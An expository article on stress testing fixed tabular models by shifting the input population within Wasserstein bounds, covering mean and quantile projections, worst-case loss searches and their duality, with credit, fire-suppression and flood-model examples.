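# Stress testing fixed tabular models with Wasserstein-bounded shifts in the data

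## The test and the distance behind it

A tabular model predicts an outcome from one row of a table, in which each column holds one feature. For example, a lender's credit model turns an applicant's income, age, job and debts into a probability of default. A stress test with Wasserstein-bounded shifts keeps the model fixed, changes the whole population of rows it receives, and records how its predictions or errors respond. The Wasserstein distance is the least effort needed to turn one population into another. The test uses it either to limit how far the population may move or to measure how far it has moved.

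Suppose the lender trained its model in years when applicants carried little debt, and now wants to know what the model will do if they become more indebted. *Evaluating Black-Box Vulnerabilities with Wasserstein-Constrained Data Perturbations* (Monteiro and Loubes, 2026) proposes testing a credit model by raising the applicants' debt-to-income ratio (debt payments as a share of income) and using the Wasserstein distance to cap the overall shift. It also mentions a diagnosis model applied to an ageing population of patients. Both examples concern the model's behavior across a population. The lender wants to know what share of the new applicants the model would approve, or how often it would be wrong about them, rather than whether one applicant's score would change if her ratio rose by two points.

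If the lender bought the model from a vendor, it can submit rows and read the outputs but cannot see the model's parameters or gradients (derivatives that measure how the output responds to a small change in each input). This black-box access is enough for any test that moves the rows by a rule that does not depend on the model and then runs the model on the moved rows.

Every test starts from a reference distribution. Usually this is the test set, the rows that the developers held back from training, with equal weight on every row. For $n$ rows $z_1,\dots,z_n$ it is

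$$P_0=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\delta_{z_i},$$

where $\delta_{z}$ is the distribution with all its mass on the row $z$. With 5,000 test rows, each row carries a mass of 1/5,000 and every other conceivable applicant carries none. That second fact will matter when it comes to choosing a distance.

The lender is worried about covariate shift, in which the distribution of the features changes but the relation between features and outcome stays the same. More applicants have a high debt ratio, but applicants with the same features default as often as before. *Quantile-constrained Wasserstein projections for robust interpretability of numerical and machine learning models* (Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues, 2022) lists covariate shift among the ways in which the assumed distribution of a model's inputs can be wrong.

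A row that the tester has moved has no observed outcome, so the model's error on it can't be measured directly. Monteiro and Loubes therefore report how the predictions change, rather than accuracy on the shifted rows. Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, instead keep every row's original outcome so that they can compute a loss. They do this by making the distance between rows with different outcomes infinite. The result is a covariate shift only if moving a row leaves its true risk of default unchanged, which may be close enough to true for a small move but probably isn't for an applicant whose debt has doubled.

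### Pricing a move from one population to another

The reference distribution is like a pile of earth, with one shovelful on each row of data, and the shifted distribution is like a second pile of the same total weight. In 1781, Gaspard Monge posed the problem of turning one pile into the other with the least work, and computer scientists call that minimum the earth mover's distance.

To measure a shift, the tester needs a cost for each move, called the ground cost. Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, write it as $c(x,y)$, the cost of transporting one unit of mass from $x$ to $y$, which is never negative and is zero only when $x$ and $y$ are the same. In most tests it is the distance between two rows, or a power of that distance, and the tester has to justify the choice. Plain Euclidean distance on raw columns treats a ten-year difference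 in age as equal to a ten-dollar difference in income, so the columns need a common scale before the distance is meaningful.

The tester also needs a plan for which mass goes where. A coupling is such a plan: a table of numbers $\pi_{ij}$, each giving the share of the total mass that travels from reference row $x_i$ to shifted row $y_j$. The shares that leave a reference row must add up to the mass of that row, and the shares that arrive at a shifted row must add up to the mass there. A plan may split a row's mass between several destinations. The Wasserstein distance of order $p$ is the cost of the cheapest plan, brought back to the scale of the original distance $d$:

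$$W_p(P_0,Q)=\Big(\min_{\pi}\sum_{i,j}\pi_{ij}\,d(x_i,y_j)^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

For continuous distributions, an integral replaces the sum. With $p=1$, the formula averages the distances that the mass travels. With $p=2$, the version Monteiro and Loubes use, it takes the square root of the average squared distance.

With a single feature nobody has to search for the cheapest plan. As *Multivariate Distributional Reinforcement Learning Using Sliced Divergences* (2026) sets out for two samples of equal size, it is enough to sort both and pair the smallest value with the smallest, the next with the next, and so on:

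$$W_p=\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|x_{(i)}-y_{(i)}\big|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

Take four applicants with debt-to-income ratios of 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent, and two populations that might replace them.

| Population | Ratios (%) | Mean | W1 from reference | W2 from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 10, 20, 30, 40 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone borrows a little more | 20, 30, 40, 50 | 35 | 10 | 10 |
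| One applicant borrows a lot more | 10, 20, 30, 80 | 35 | 10 | 20 |

If all four applicants borrow a little more, each sorted pair lies 10 points apart, so W1 is $(10+10+10+10)/4=10$ and W2 is $\sqrt{(100+100+100+100)/4}=10$. If one applicant borrows a lot more, three pairs coincide and the fourth lies 40 points apart, so W1 is again $40/4=10$, but W2 is $\sqrt{1600/4}=20$. The mean rises by 10 points in both populations. Squaring gives one long move more weight than several short ones with the same total length, so a tester who worries about shifts concentrated in a few extreme rows has a reason to prefer W2.

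The first of these shifts also shows why the definition needs a minimum over plans. Another plan would leave the mass at 20, 30 and 40 where it is and move the mass at 10 all the way to 50. Its average distance is also 10, so it ties with the sorted pairing for W1, but its root mean square distance is 20, which is larger than the sorted pairing's, so W2 is based on the sorted pairing. With many features, sorting no longer works and a computer has to search for the best pairing. Testers who have moved the rows themselves can skip that search if an upper bound on W2 is enough. The root mean square of their moves is such a bound, because W2 is the smallest root mean square distance of any valid plan. Blanchet and Murthy use the same property to find a safe value for the size of a neighbourhood.

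W1 and W2 are in the units of the ground distance, here percentage points of debt ratio, so a W1 of 10 can't be interpreted without knowing the feature and its scale. *Severe but Harmless* (2026), a study of frozen forecasting models for sensor readings of speed or flow, uses W1 to measure shifts that had already occurred, such as the change from the usual days to weekends. To compare settings, it divides each distance by the largest one in the same dataset.

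Once there is a distance, there is a neighbourhood. The Wasserstein ball of radius $\varepsilon$ holds every distribution at most $\varepsilon$ away from the reference distribution:

$$B_\varepsilon(P_0)=\{\,Q : W_p(P_0,Q)\le \varepsilon\,\}.$$

At radius zero, the ball contains only the reference distribution. At radius 10, a W1 ball around the four applicants contains both shifted populations in the table, while a W2 ball contains only the one in which everyone borrows a little more. *Robustness of Diffusion Models under Distribution Shift* (2026) uses a W2 ball to model deployment shifts for a different kind of system, and notes that neither the reference nor the shifted distribution needs a density. Tabular tests depend on this property because a test set has no density.

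The radius limits how far rows move on average, so a single row can move much further. With 10,000 test rows and a radius of 10, a W2 ball contains the population in which one applicant's ratio has risen by 1,000 points and nobody else's has changed. A W1 ball of the same radius allows a rise of 100,000 points. The distance bound keeps shifted populations close to the original. Monteiro and Loubes write that it also keeps them realistic, but that depends partly on where the moved rows land, which the radius alone does not determine.

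### Why relative entropy breaks down on a table of rows

The older and more popular way to draw a neighbourhood around a distribution uses relative entropy, also known as the Kullback-Leibler or KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q,P_0)=\sum_{z}Q(z)\log\frac{Q(z)}{P_0(z)}.$$

The divergence compares the weight of each row under the two distributions and ignores how far apart the rows are. If $Q$ puts any mass on a row where $P_0$ has none, the ratio of the weights has a zero denominator and the divergence is infinite. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) state in *Distributionally Robust Optimization* that the divergence can be finite only if $Q$ is absolutely continuous with respect to $P_0$. For a test set, this means that $Q$ puts mass only on the observed rows.

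If each of the four applicants' ratios rises by one hundredth of a percentage point, a change no lender would care about, W1 and W2 are both 0.01. Relative entropy is infinite, just as it would be if every ratio had doubled. Relative entropy can handle reweighting, which keeps the observed rows and changes only how much each one counts. Weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 on the four applicants raise the mean ratio from 25 to 30 at a divergence of about 0.11 (and a W1 of 5). But no choice of weights can raise the mean above 40, the highest ratio in the sample, so reweighting can't help a lender who is worried about a population more indebted than any it has seen.

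The order of the two arguments matters. Kuhn and colleagues point out that $\mathrm{KL}(P_0,Q)$ defines a different set, which admits new rows as long as every observed row keeps some of its mass. But in the population where everyone borrows a little more, nobody has a ratio of 10 any longer, so the divergence is infinite in this direction too. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, conclude that for continuous data, a true distribution with a density lies outside every such set around any sample, because it gives zero probability to any single point.

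*Data-driven two-stage conic optimization with zero-one uncertainties* (2020) raises a similar problem with rare events. If an event is missing from the sample, every distribution in the usual KL neighbourhood gives it probability zero. A Wasserstein ball can include distributions that give the event positive probability, and how much they can give it depends on its distance from the sampled data.

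Relative entropy has the advantage of only reweighting real rows, so no applicant in the shifted population can have an impossible combination of age and job. A Wasserstein shift can reach values that aren't in the data, but it doesn't guarantee that the combinations are possible.

### Three ways to run the test

The ball and the distance give three forms of the test:

- **Projection.** The tester names a target, such as a mean debt ratio of 35 instead of 25, and runs the model on the distribution closest to the reference distribution among those that meet it.
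- **Worst-case search.** The tester fixes a radius and looks inside the ball for the distribution on which the model's average loss is highest.
- **Breaking shift.** The tester fixes a level of loss that would be unacceptable and looks for the smallest shift that raises the model's loss to that level.

*A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) favours breaking-shift measures as more intuitive, because a worst-case search requires the tester to fix the size of the neighbourhood in advance. A breaking-shift measure also requires a choice in advance, that of a loss threshold, but a lender can probably name a tolerable error rate more easily than a tolerable Wasserstein distance.

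### Origins in bank stress tests and robust training

The idea of a stress test comes from finance. In *Systematic and Systemic Stress Tests*, Summer and Breuer (2019) ask which plausible scenarios lead to losses large enough to substantially impair a bank's business. Supervisors commonly answer this question by specifying shocks to risk factors and propagating them through a portfolio (*Generating Plausible Stress Scenarios via Large Deviations*, 2026). In *Systematic stress tests with entropic plausibility constraints*, Breuer and Csiszár (2013) argue that handpicked scenarios can misrepresent the risk because the people choosing them may miss dangerous ones or include ones too implausible to take seriously.

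*How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios* (2009) defined a region of plausible scenarios and systematically searched it for the worst portfolio loss. Breuer and Csiszár then let a scenario be a whole distribution of risk factors instead of a single outcome, and searched for the worst distribution within a relative entropy ball. The worst-case search for tabular models replaces the portfolio loss with the model's loss, and relative entropy with the Wasserstein distance. A risk manager may start from a smooth density such as a normal distribution, which covers every possible value, so relative entropy stays finite under moderate shifts. A test set is a finite list of points, so relative entropy becomes infinite when a shift moves any probability to a value outside that list, while the Wasserstein distance stays finite.

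The mathematics of the ball owes more to distributionally robust optimization, the study of decisions that hold up under the worst distribution in a given set. Kuhn and colleagues trace it to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of how much stock a newsvendor should order when he knows only the mean and variance of demand. Sets of that sort turned out to be too generous, since very different distributions can share the same mean and variance, and researchers later moved to neighbourhoods with an adjustable radius around a reference distribution. In machine learning the decision is the choice of the model's parameters $\theta$, and robust training solves

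$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{Q\in B_\varepsilon(P_0)}\;\mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[\ell(\theta,Z)\big],$$

where $\ell(\theta,Z)$ is the loss of the model on a row $Z$ together with its outcome. The inner maximum finds the worst distribution for a given model, and the outer minimum changes the model until its worst case is as mild as possible.

Evaluating a fixed model drops the outer minimum, because the lender's deployed model already fixes the parameters. A worst-case search computes only the inner maximum. It returns a loss and, if the search succeeds, the population that causes that loss. Blanchet and Murthy had studied this inner problem on its own, to bound quantities such as an insurer's probability of ruin when the assumed probability model may be wrong. Blanchet and colleagues say they offer a way to evaluate models, not a robust training algorithm, and they cite earlier experiments in which models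 trained to withstand distribution shifts still lost a good deal of performance on real ones. A lender who has bought a robustly trained model therefore has as much reason to test it as any other model.

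## Shifting a feature to a chosen value

A lender who expects older applicants can put the expectation into a number: the mean age will be 65 instead of 55. Of the many populations with that mean age, the projection is the one closest to the reference distribution. Monteiro and Loubes set up the problem for any continuous function $\Phi$ of a row whose average the tester wants to fix at a target $t$:

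$$\min_{Q}\;W_2^2(P_0,Q)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}_{Q}[\Phi(X)]=t.$$

For the mean age, $\Phi(x)$ is the age recorded in row $x$, and $t$ is 65. If $\Phi$ returns several numbers, $t$ is a list of targets.

The model does not appear in this problem, so one shifted table will do for every model the lender wants to compare.

### Where each row goes

Searching over all distributions sounds hopeless, but Monteiro and Loubes prove that a single rule moves every row. A row at $y$ goes to

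$$T_\lambda(y)\in\arg\min_{x}\big\{\|x-y\|^2-\lambda^\top\Phi(x)\big\},$$

where the tester picks $\lambda$ so that the moved rows meet the target:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Phi\big(T_\lambda(z_i)\big)=t.$$

Each row moves to the point that minimizes the squared distance moved minus $\lambda$ times the value of $\Phi$ at that point. When $\lambda$ is zero, every row stays where it is. As $\lambda$ rises, the rows move to points with higher values of $\Phi$, and the tester stops raising it when the average of $\Phi$ reaches $t$.

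The rule gives the closest distribution that meets the target. For each reference row $y$, $T_\lambda(y)$ minimizes the cost minus the subsidy, so no plan for moving the reference rows to another population can make the average of this difference smaller. If the other population also meets the target, it has the same average of $\Phi$ and therefore the same average subsidy. The other plan's average cost must then be at least as high as the rule's.

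This argument requires a $\lambda$ that hits the target exactly, and for some functions none exists. Suppose the table has a single row with one feature, which is now 0 and must stay between 0 and 1, and the tester wants the average of $x^4$ to be 0.5. The smallest shift that meets this target leaves half of the row's mass at 0 and moves the other half to 1, for an average squared distance of 0.5. Moving the whole row to 0.84 also meets the target, but the average squared distance is then 0.71. Monteiro and Loubes state that every solution moves each row to a single point. This isn't true in general, but it holds for the shifts in a feature's mean that they use in their experiments.

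They also derive a dual problem, which replaces the search over distributions with a search over $\lambda$:

$$\max_{\lambda}\Big\{\lambda^\top t+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{x}\big\{\|x-z_i\|^2-\lambda^\top\Phi(x)\big\}\Big\}.$$

The maximum equals the squared distance to the projection. With one target, the search is over a single number, $\lambda$, however many rows and features the table has. Any trial value of $\lambda$ gives a lower bound on the squared distance, so a tester who stops early still knows that the target is at least a certain distance away. The dual also gives the correct value for the row that had to split, which is 0.5 at $\lambda=1$.

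The test set is only a sample of the lender's applicants, so its projection may differ from that of the whole population. Monteiro and Loubes prove that if the reference distributions converge weakly to the population's distribution, their projections converge weakly to its projection. (Weak convergence means that the average of every bounded continuous function converges.) They assume that the features lie in a closed and bounded region, and they give no rate of convergence. Many tabular models aren't continuous, since a decision tree's output jumps at each split. For such a model, the share of approvals is sure to converge only if the limiting population has no mass exactly on the jumps.

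The sampling error of a mean is easy to calculate. If ages have a standard deviation of 15 years, the mean of 400 test rows has a standard error of 0.75 years, so the number of years the tester must add to reach a mean of 65 is uncertain by the same amount.

### Raising a mean

Let $\Phi(x)=x_1$, the feature that the tester wants to stress. Each row then minimises

$$\|x-y\|^2-\lambda x_1 .$$

The derivative with respect to any other feature is $2(x_j-y_j)$, which is zero only if that feature stays put. The derivative with respect to the stressed feature is $2(x_1-y_1)-\lambda$, so the minimum lies at

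$$x_1=y_1+\frac{\lambda}{2}.$$

The step $\lambda/2$ doesn't depend on $y$, so every row moves by the same amount. The mean moves by that amount too. If the old mean is $m$, the step must be $t-m$, and since every row travels exactly that far,

$$W_2(P_0,Q)=|t-m|.$$

Take five people aged 25, 40, 55, 70 and 85, whose mean age is 55. To raise the mean to 65, the projection changes their ages to 35, 50, 65, 80 and 95. Each age moves by 10, so W2 is 10, and $\lambda$ is 20. For a mean, the dual reduces to $\lambda(t-m)-\lambda^2/4$. At $\lambda=20$ this is $200-100=100$, which equals the square of W2.

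Other populations with a mean of 65 are further away in W2, because the average of the squared moves is never smaller than the square of the average move, and the two are equal only when all the moves are the same. For example, if a 75-year-old replaces the 25-year-old, the sorted ages differ by 15, 15, 15, 5 and 0, and W2 is about 11.8. W1 does not single out the uniform shift, because every population that raises the mean to 65 without lowering any of the sorted ages is at a W1 distance of 10.

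Monteiro and Loubes explain the uniqueness of the mean shift differently, but their explanation contains a minor error. They call the linear function $\Phi$ strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards at least as fast as some parabola, and they require $\lambda$ to be negative. A linear function has no curvature. The shift is unique because the squared distance has a second derivative of 2, whatever the value of $\lambda$. The error doesn't affect their formula, but a reader who took the condition on $\lambda$ literally would conclude that the method can only lower a mean, since raising one requires a positive $\lambda$.

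A uniform shift preserves the differences between rows, so the feature's variance and its correlations with other features do not change. However, it can move some rows to values that no applicant could have.

Monteiro and Loubes describe their approach as a search within a Wasserstein radius, but in their experiments they choose a target and get the radius as a result. For a single mean, converting between the two is easy, because the highest mean in a W2 ball of radius 10 is exactly 10 above the original, and adding 10 to every value reaches it. For other constraints, the tester has to compute the distance from the moved rows or from the dual.

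Statisticians used this output before anyone stress tested models with it. *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning* (2016) studies the distance from a sample to the nearest distribution that satisfies a given equation about averages, and uses that distance to build confidence regions for the equation's parameters.

The lender can also set a minimum, such as a mean age of at least 65. The same rule then applies with $\lambda \ge 0$. If the reference population already meets the minimum, $\lambda$ is zero and no data point moves.

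### A common scale for different features

To set comparable targets for several features in turn, Monteiro and Loubes use a stress parameter $\tau$ that runs from −1 to 1. Write $q_{0.05}$ for the 5% quantile of the feature, the value that separates the lowest twentieth of the rows from the rest, and $q_{0.95}$ for the 95% quantile. The target mean is

$$t=\begin{cases}m+\tau\,(m-q_{0.05}) & \text{if } -1\le\tau\le 0,\\[2pt] m+\tau\,(q_{0.95}-m) & \text{if } 0\le\tau\le 1.\end{cases}$$

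At $\tau=0$ the data are unchanged. At $\tau=-1$ the mean falls to the original 5% quantile, and at $\tau=1$ it rises to the original 95% quantile. With only five people, those quantiles are the youngest and oldest ages, 25 and 85. Setting $\tau=1$ therefore adds 30 years to everyone's age, and $\tau=1/3$ adds 10, which gives a mean of 65.

Monteiro and Loubes train each model once and project the test set at 21 evenly spaced values of $\tau$. For a classifier, they plot the share of rows that receive the positive label at each value, and for a regression model, the mean and variance of the predictions. They use two public datasets, Adult Income and Boston Housing.

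The shifts at the ends of the scale are severe. If the feature has a symmetric distribution, half of the shifted rows at $\tau=1$ exceed a value that only one row in twenty exceeded before. Most deployment shifts are probably much milder, so the middle of a curve deserves more attention than its ends.

Values of $\tau$ that are equal in size don't always produce equal Wasserstein distances. If debt ratios have a mean of 20, a 5% quantile of 5 and a 95% quantile of 60, then $\tau=-1$ lowers every ratio by 15 points and $\tau=1$ raises every ratio by 40. A model may therefore look more sensitive on the right of the plot just because the shift there is larger. In columns that are mostly zeros, the shift can even go in the wrong direction. If 96 rows in 100 record no capital loss, the 95% quantile is zero, which is below the mean, so setting $\tau$ to 1 lowers the mean instead of raising it.

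The scale comes from *Entropic Variable Projection for Model Explainability and Interretability* (Bachoc, Gamboa and colleagues, 2018), which projects with relative entropy and so reweights the observed rows. Reweighting can't move a feature's mean outside its observed range, so quantiles are natural endpoints there.

Monteiro and Loubes chose models that are insensitive to the scale of the features because they held that standardization would compromise the analysis. Whether it does depends on how the deployed system standardizes. If the system subtracts the fixed mean of the training data, the shift reaches the model intact. If it recomputes the mean on each new batch of rows, it subtracts the whole shift, and the model receives the same inputs as before. A tester who sees no change at all in the model's response should rule out this second case before calling the model robust.

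### Joint shifts, spreads and products

A model may work well on older applicants and on more indebted ones but fail on applicants who are both. For example, a decision tree might reject only people who are over 60 and have a debt ratio above 40%. To test for this, the lender sets two target means at once. The derivation is the same as before, with one $\lambda$ for each feature, so each feature moves by its own constant amount. By Pythagoras, shifts of 0.3 and 0.4 standard deviations on standardized columns give a W2 distance of 0.5. Testing every combination of 21 values of $\tau$ per feature requires 441 shifted tables for each pair of features.

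Constraints on squares change the spread. If the tester fixes the average of a feature and of its square, which amounts to fixing its mean and variance, the rule becomes

$$x_1=\frac{y_1+\lambda_1/2}{1-\lambda_2}.$$

The projection stretches or shrinks the feature around its mean and may also move the mean. To keep the mean age at 55 and widen the spread by a third, it changes the five ages to 15, 35, 55, 75 and 95. The middle age stays the same, the ages at the ends move by 10 years, and W2 is about 7.1. A lender might run this test before offering its product to people with a wider range of ages.

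Constraints on a product change how two features go together. When the tester measures both features from their means, the average product is their covariance, and a row at $(y_1,y_2)$ moves to

$$x_1=\frac{y_1+\tfrac{\lambda}{2}y_2}{1-\lambda^2/4},\qquad x_2=\frac{y_2+\tfrac{\lambda}{2}y_1}{1-\lambda^2/4},$$

provided that $\lambda$ lies between −2 and 2. With $\lambda=1$, a row at $(3,3)$ goes to $(6,6)$, while a row at $(3,-3)$ goes to $(2,-2)$. Rows on which the features agree move outwards and rows on which they disagree move inwards, so the covariance rises.

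For a more complicated $\Phi$ there may be no formula for the destination. Monteiro and Loubes then suggest gradient descent, which starts at some point and repeatedly takes a small step downhill:

$$x^{(s+1)}=x^{(s)}-\eta_s\big[\,2\,(x^{(s)}-y)-\lambda^\top\nabla\Phi(x^{(s)})\,\big],$$

with step size $\eta_s$. The tester does this for every row at a trial value of $\lambda$, checks the average, and adjusts $\lambda$. If the quantity to minimise has several valleys, the descent may end in the wrong one, and then the shifted population meets the target without being the closest that does.

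$\Phi$ can also be the output of the model itself. A lender could then look for the closest population to which a neural network gives a mean score of 0.6. This requires the network's gradients, whereas the rest of the method needs only black-box access.

Shifting means takes little computation. With $n$ rows and $k$ stressed features, the tester adds a constant to each of $k$ columns, so the computing time grows in proportion to $nk$ and doesn't depend on how many other features the table has. With a general $\Phi$, the time is still linear in the number of rows, but the gradient may take longer to compute as features are added. In practice, running the model on the shifted tables will usually take longer than making them.

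### Moving quantiles instead of means

Forecasts often come as quantiles. Il Idrissi and colleagues give the example of economists who know that the median wage in a country was \$2,000, expect a shock to lower it by \$200, and want to know whether they can still trust their model. They also point out that the European Banking Authority used daily percentiles of value at risk, a measure of potential losses, to generate scenarios for its 2021 stress test of banks. Quantiles also exist for every distribution, while some distributions have no finite mean.

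Their method moves chosen quantiles of a feature to new values and finds the distribution with those quantiles that is closest to the original in W2. In the 2024 journal version of their paper, they also require the shift to preserve the dependence between features. They describe this dependence by the copula, which contains only rank information when computed from a data table. For example, it shows whether the oldest applicants also have the highest incomes, but not their actual ages or incomes.

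To keep the ranks, they move each feature by an increasing map. The tester looks up the fraction of the reference rows at or below a value, and replaces the value with the one at the same fraction of the new distribution:

$$T_j(x_j)=F^{-1}_{Q_j}\big(F_{P_j}(x_j)\big),$$

where $F_{P_j}$ is the old cumulative distribution of feature $j$ and $F^{-1}_{Q_j}$ is its new quantile function. If the map is strictly increasing, nobody overtakes or catches up with anybody else, so the copula stays the same and so do all the rank correlations. Il Idrissi and colleagues show that the squared W2 distance then splits into a sum of one-feature distances. A tester can solve for each feature separately, even in a wide table.

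If the only constraints are on quantiles, the solution moves the mass between the old quantile and the new one to the new one and leaves everything else in place. In the wage example, everybody who earned between \$1,800 and \$2,000 now earns exactly \$1,800. If a tenth of the population had wages spread evenly over that range, this shift in the median has a W2 of about 37. Lowering the mean by \$200 instead would lower every wage by \$200, which is a W2 of 200.

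The closest distribution has a lump of people at \$1,800 and nobody between that wage and \$2,000. Il Idrissi and colleagues reject it because the test would never try the model on wages in the gap. It also fails to preserve ranks, since people who used to earn different wages now tie.

They therefore smooth the new quantile function. Between one chosen quantile and the next, it has to be a polynomial that never decreases, and neighbouring pieces have to meet. Among all such functions, they choose the one with the smallest average squared difference from the old quantile function. This is a convex problem with a single solution, and a standard solver can work on all the pieces in parallel. In their limited trials, polynomials of degree 7 or less were often accurate enough. They can't require the polynomials to be strictly increasing, because there might then be no closest function, so a tester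 has to check the solution for flat stretches afterwards. They found none in their experiments.

### Fires and floods

To demonstrate the method on a classifier, Il Idrissi and colleagues used data from 15,390 experiments in which researchers tried to put out small fires with sound waves. Loudspeakers drove air out of an opening towards burning fuel. Each row records the fuel, the size of the tank, the distance to the flame, the frequency and pressure of the sound, the speed of the airflow, and whether the fire went out. The classifier, a neural network with one layer of 100 neurons, classified 94.26% of the held-out rows correctly.

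They stressed the airflow to probe a boundary in the network's predictions, since it had never predicted failure for an observed row with an airflow above 12.3 metres per second. They applied 14 constraints at once. These kept the minimum and maximum, held the quantiles from 10% to 60%, in steps of five points, at their original values, and moved the 80% quantile from 12 metres per second to values between 9.5 and 14.5.

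As the 80% quantile rose, the network predicted that more fires would go out, as expected. Larger shifts in either direction changed more predictions. The ranking of the features by importance barely changed. Il Idrissi and colleagues also plotted each row's old airflow against its new one and marked the rows whose prediction had changed. They found that small changes in airflow flipped predictions near 12 metres per second, but not between 7 and 10 or between 13 and 17. They conclude that the network is robust except close to its decision boundary.

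That conclusion seems a little generous. The same plot also shows predictions flipping after small changes at airflows below 5 metres per second. Il Idrissi and colleagues leave these flips uninterpreted because they had designed the shift to probe the other end of the range. Those rows probably moved only because a quantile function fixed at chosen points can still vary between them. This makes the flips more worrying, because the network's predictions changed after moves that nobody had intended as a stress. A second test with a shift at the low end would have taken little extra work.

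The shifted rows describe fires that were never lit, so there are no observed outcomes to show which of the changed predictions were wrong. Il Idrissi and colleagues avoid this problem in another case, where a formula gives the correct answer for any row. It calculates a river's highest yearly water level from six inputs, including the flow and a coefficient for the roughness of the riverbed. They trained a neural network on 500,000 simulated rows to approximate the formula, and it explained 99.5% of the variance on new rows from the same distribution.

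Il Idrissi and colleagues then widened the range of the roughness coefficient from 20–50 to as much as 5–65, adjusted the quantiles of three other inputs, and ran both the formula and the network on the shifted rows. The mean, variance and central 95% of the water levels still agreed between the two, but as the range widened, the maximum rose steeply in the formula and hardly changed in the network. In the formula, water depth is proportional to the coefficient raised to the power −3/5, so lowering the coefficient from 20 to 5 multiplies the depth by about 2.3, and the network's training data had no coefficients below 20. They advise against using the network to study rare events, which are the main reason to model floods.

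## Searching for the worst distribution within a radius

Raising a mean tests one guess about how applicants will change, and the model may be far more sensitive to a change nobody thought of. In a worst-case search, the tester sets only a radius $\varepsilon$ and tries to find

$$\sup_{Q\in B_\varepsilon(P_0)}\mathbb{E}_{Q}[\ell(Z)].$$

Here $\ell(Z)$ is the fixed model's loss, and the supremum is the highest average loss in the ball, or the value that the averages approach if no population reaches it. Each row keeps its observed outcome when it moves. The worst population depends on where the model makes mistakes, so it differs between models, unlike a projection.

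### One multiplier and a separate search around each row

The ball contains infinitely many distributions. Blanchet and Murthy prove that the tester only has to search over one number and, for each row, over the places where that row could go:

$$\sup_{Q\in B_\varepsilon(P_0)}\mathbb{E}_{Q}[\ell(Z)]=\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\Big\{\lambda\,\varepsilon^p+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sup_{z}\big\{\ell(z)-\lambda\,d(z_i,z)^p\big\}\Big\}.$$

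Moving row $z_i$ to $z$ has a ground cost of $d(z_i,z)^p$, and the ball limits the average ground cost to $\varepsilon^p$. The multiplier $\lambda$ is the penalty per unit of ground cost. For each test row, the inner supremum is the largest value of the loss minus the penalty over all possible destinations. Leaving the row in place has no penalty, so this value is never below the row's present loss. The term $\lambda\varepsilon^p$ is the penalty for an average ground cost exactly at the limit.

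The right-hand side is at least as large as the left for every $\lambda$. When a row moves from $z_i$ to $z$, its new loss is the sum of $\ell(z)-\lambda d(z_i,z)^p$ and $\lambda d(z_i,z)^p$. The first term is at most the inner supremum for that row, and the second averages at most $\lambda\varepsilon^p$ over any population in the ball. It is harder to prove that the two sides are equal at the best $\lambda$. Blanchet and Murthy prove this for upper semicontinuous losses, meaning that a loss with a jump takes the higher value at the jump.

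The best $\lambda$ is the rate at which the worst loss rises as the budget grows. If it is zero, the budget is already large enough to move every row to the highest loss available, so increasing it further does not raise the worst loss.

The test is meaningless if the loss grows faster than the ground cost because, as Blanchet and Murthy point out, the worst loss is then infinite at every positive radius. Suppose a linear regression predicts how much a borrower will repay, and the tester measures squared error in a W1 ball. Moving a hundredth of the mass a hundred times as far gives the same W1 distance but adds roughly a hundred times as much squared error. The tester can avoid this by using W2 or by limiting the range of each feature. The problem doesn't arise for an ensemble of decision trees, because its predictions are bounded.

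Three groups published versions of the duality result within about a year. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn proved it for a finite sample and for losses with a particular structure. Blanchet and Murthy allowed almost any starting distribution, including that of a random process, and a wide class of costs. Gao and Kleywegt released a very similar theorem a few days later, for costs that are powers of a distance. Blanchet and Murthy suspect that the proof of that theorem fails in infinite-dimensional spaces, but this doesn't matter for a table with a fixed number of numeric columns.

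### Moving the cheapest rows first

For a classifier, the simplest loss is 1 when the prediction is wrong and 0 when it is right, so that the average loss is the error rate. Let $c_i$ be the lowest cost of moving row $i$ to a place where the model gets its outcome wrong. If the model is already wrong about the row, $c_i$ is zero. Moving a row anywhere other than to its nearest error wastes budget, so the formula shrinks to

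$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\Big\{\lambda\,\varepsilon^p+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max(0,\,1-\lambda c_i)\Big\}.$$

Blanchet and Murthy show that the worst distribution moves every row with $c_i$ below $1/\lambda$ and leaves every row with $c_i$ above $1/\lambda$ in place. In practice, the tester sorts the rows by $c_i$ and moves them in increasing order until the budget runs out.

Suppose a model is already wrong about one of ten applicants, and the other nine are 2, 4, 6, 10, 15, 20, 25, 30 and 40 points of debt-to-income ratio away from an error. A W1 radius of 1.5 allows a total movement of 15 points across the ten rows. The three shortest moves use 12 of these. The remaining 3 points cover three tenths of the 10-point move, so that applicant's row splits, with 30% of its mass moving and 70% staying. The worst error rate is $(1+3+0.3)/10=43\%$, up from 10%. The formula gives the same result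 at $\lambda=0.1$, where the first term is 0.15 and the second is 0.28. Each further 0.1 of radius adds one percentage point to the error rate until the whole split row has moved.

In a W2 ball of the same radius, the budget for squared distance is $10\times 1.5^2=22.5$, and the moves use 4, 16, 36 and so on. The tester can make the first two moves and 7% of the third, for an error rate of 30.7%. Squaring the distances doesn't change the order of the rows.

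This is the fractional knapsack problem, in which someone fills a bag with the items worth the most per unit of weight and may cut the last one to fit. *Tight Robustness Certificates and Wasserstein Distributional Attacks for Deep Neural Networks* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025) takes the connection from earlier work by Ho-Nguyen and Wright. Only the last row needs cutting, and a tester who wants a table of whole applicants can leave that row in place, which lowers the error rate by less than $1/n$, or 0.02 percentage points for 5,000 rows.

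Once the tester knows the costs, the same sorted list gives the worst error rate at every radius without running the model again. The tester can therefore plot the worst error rate against the radius before choosing a radius.

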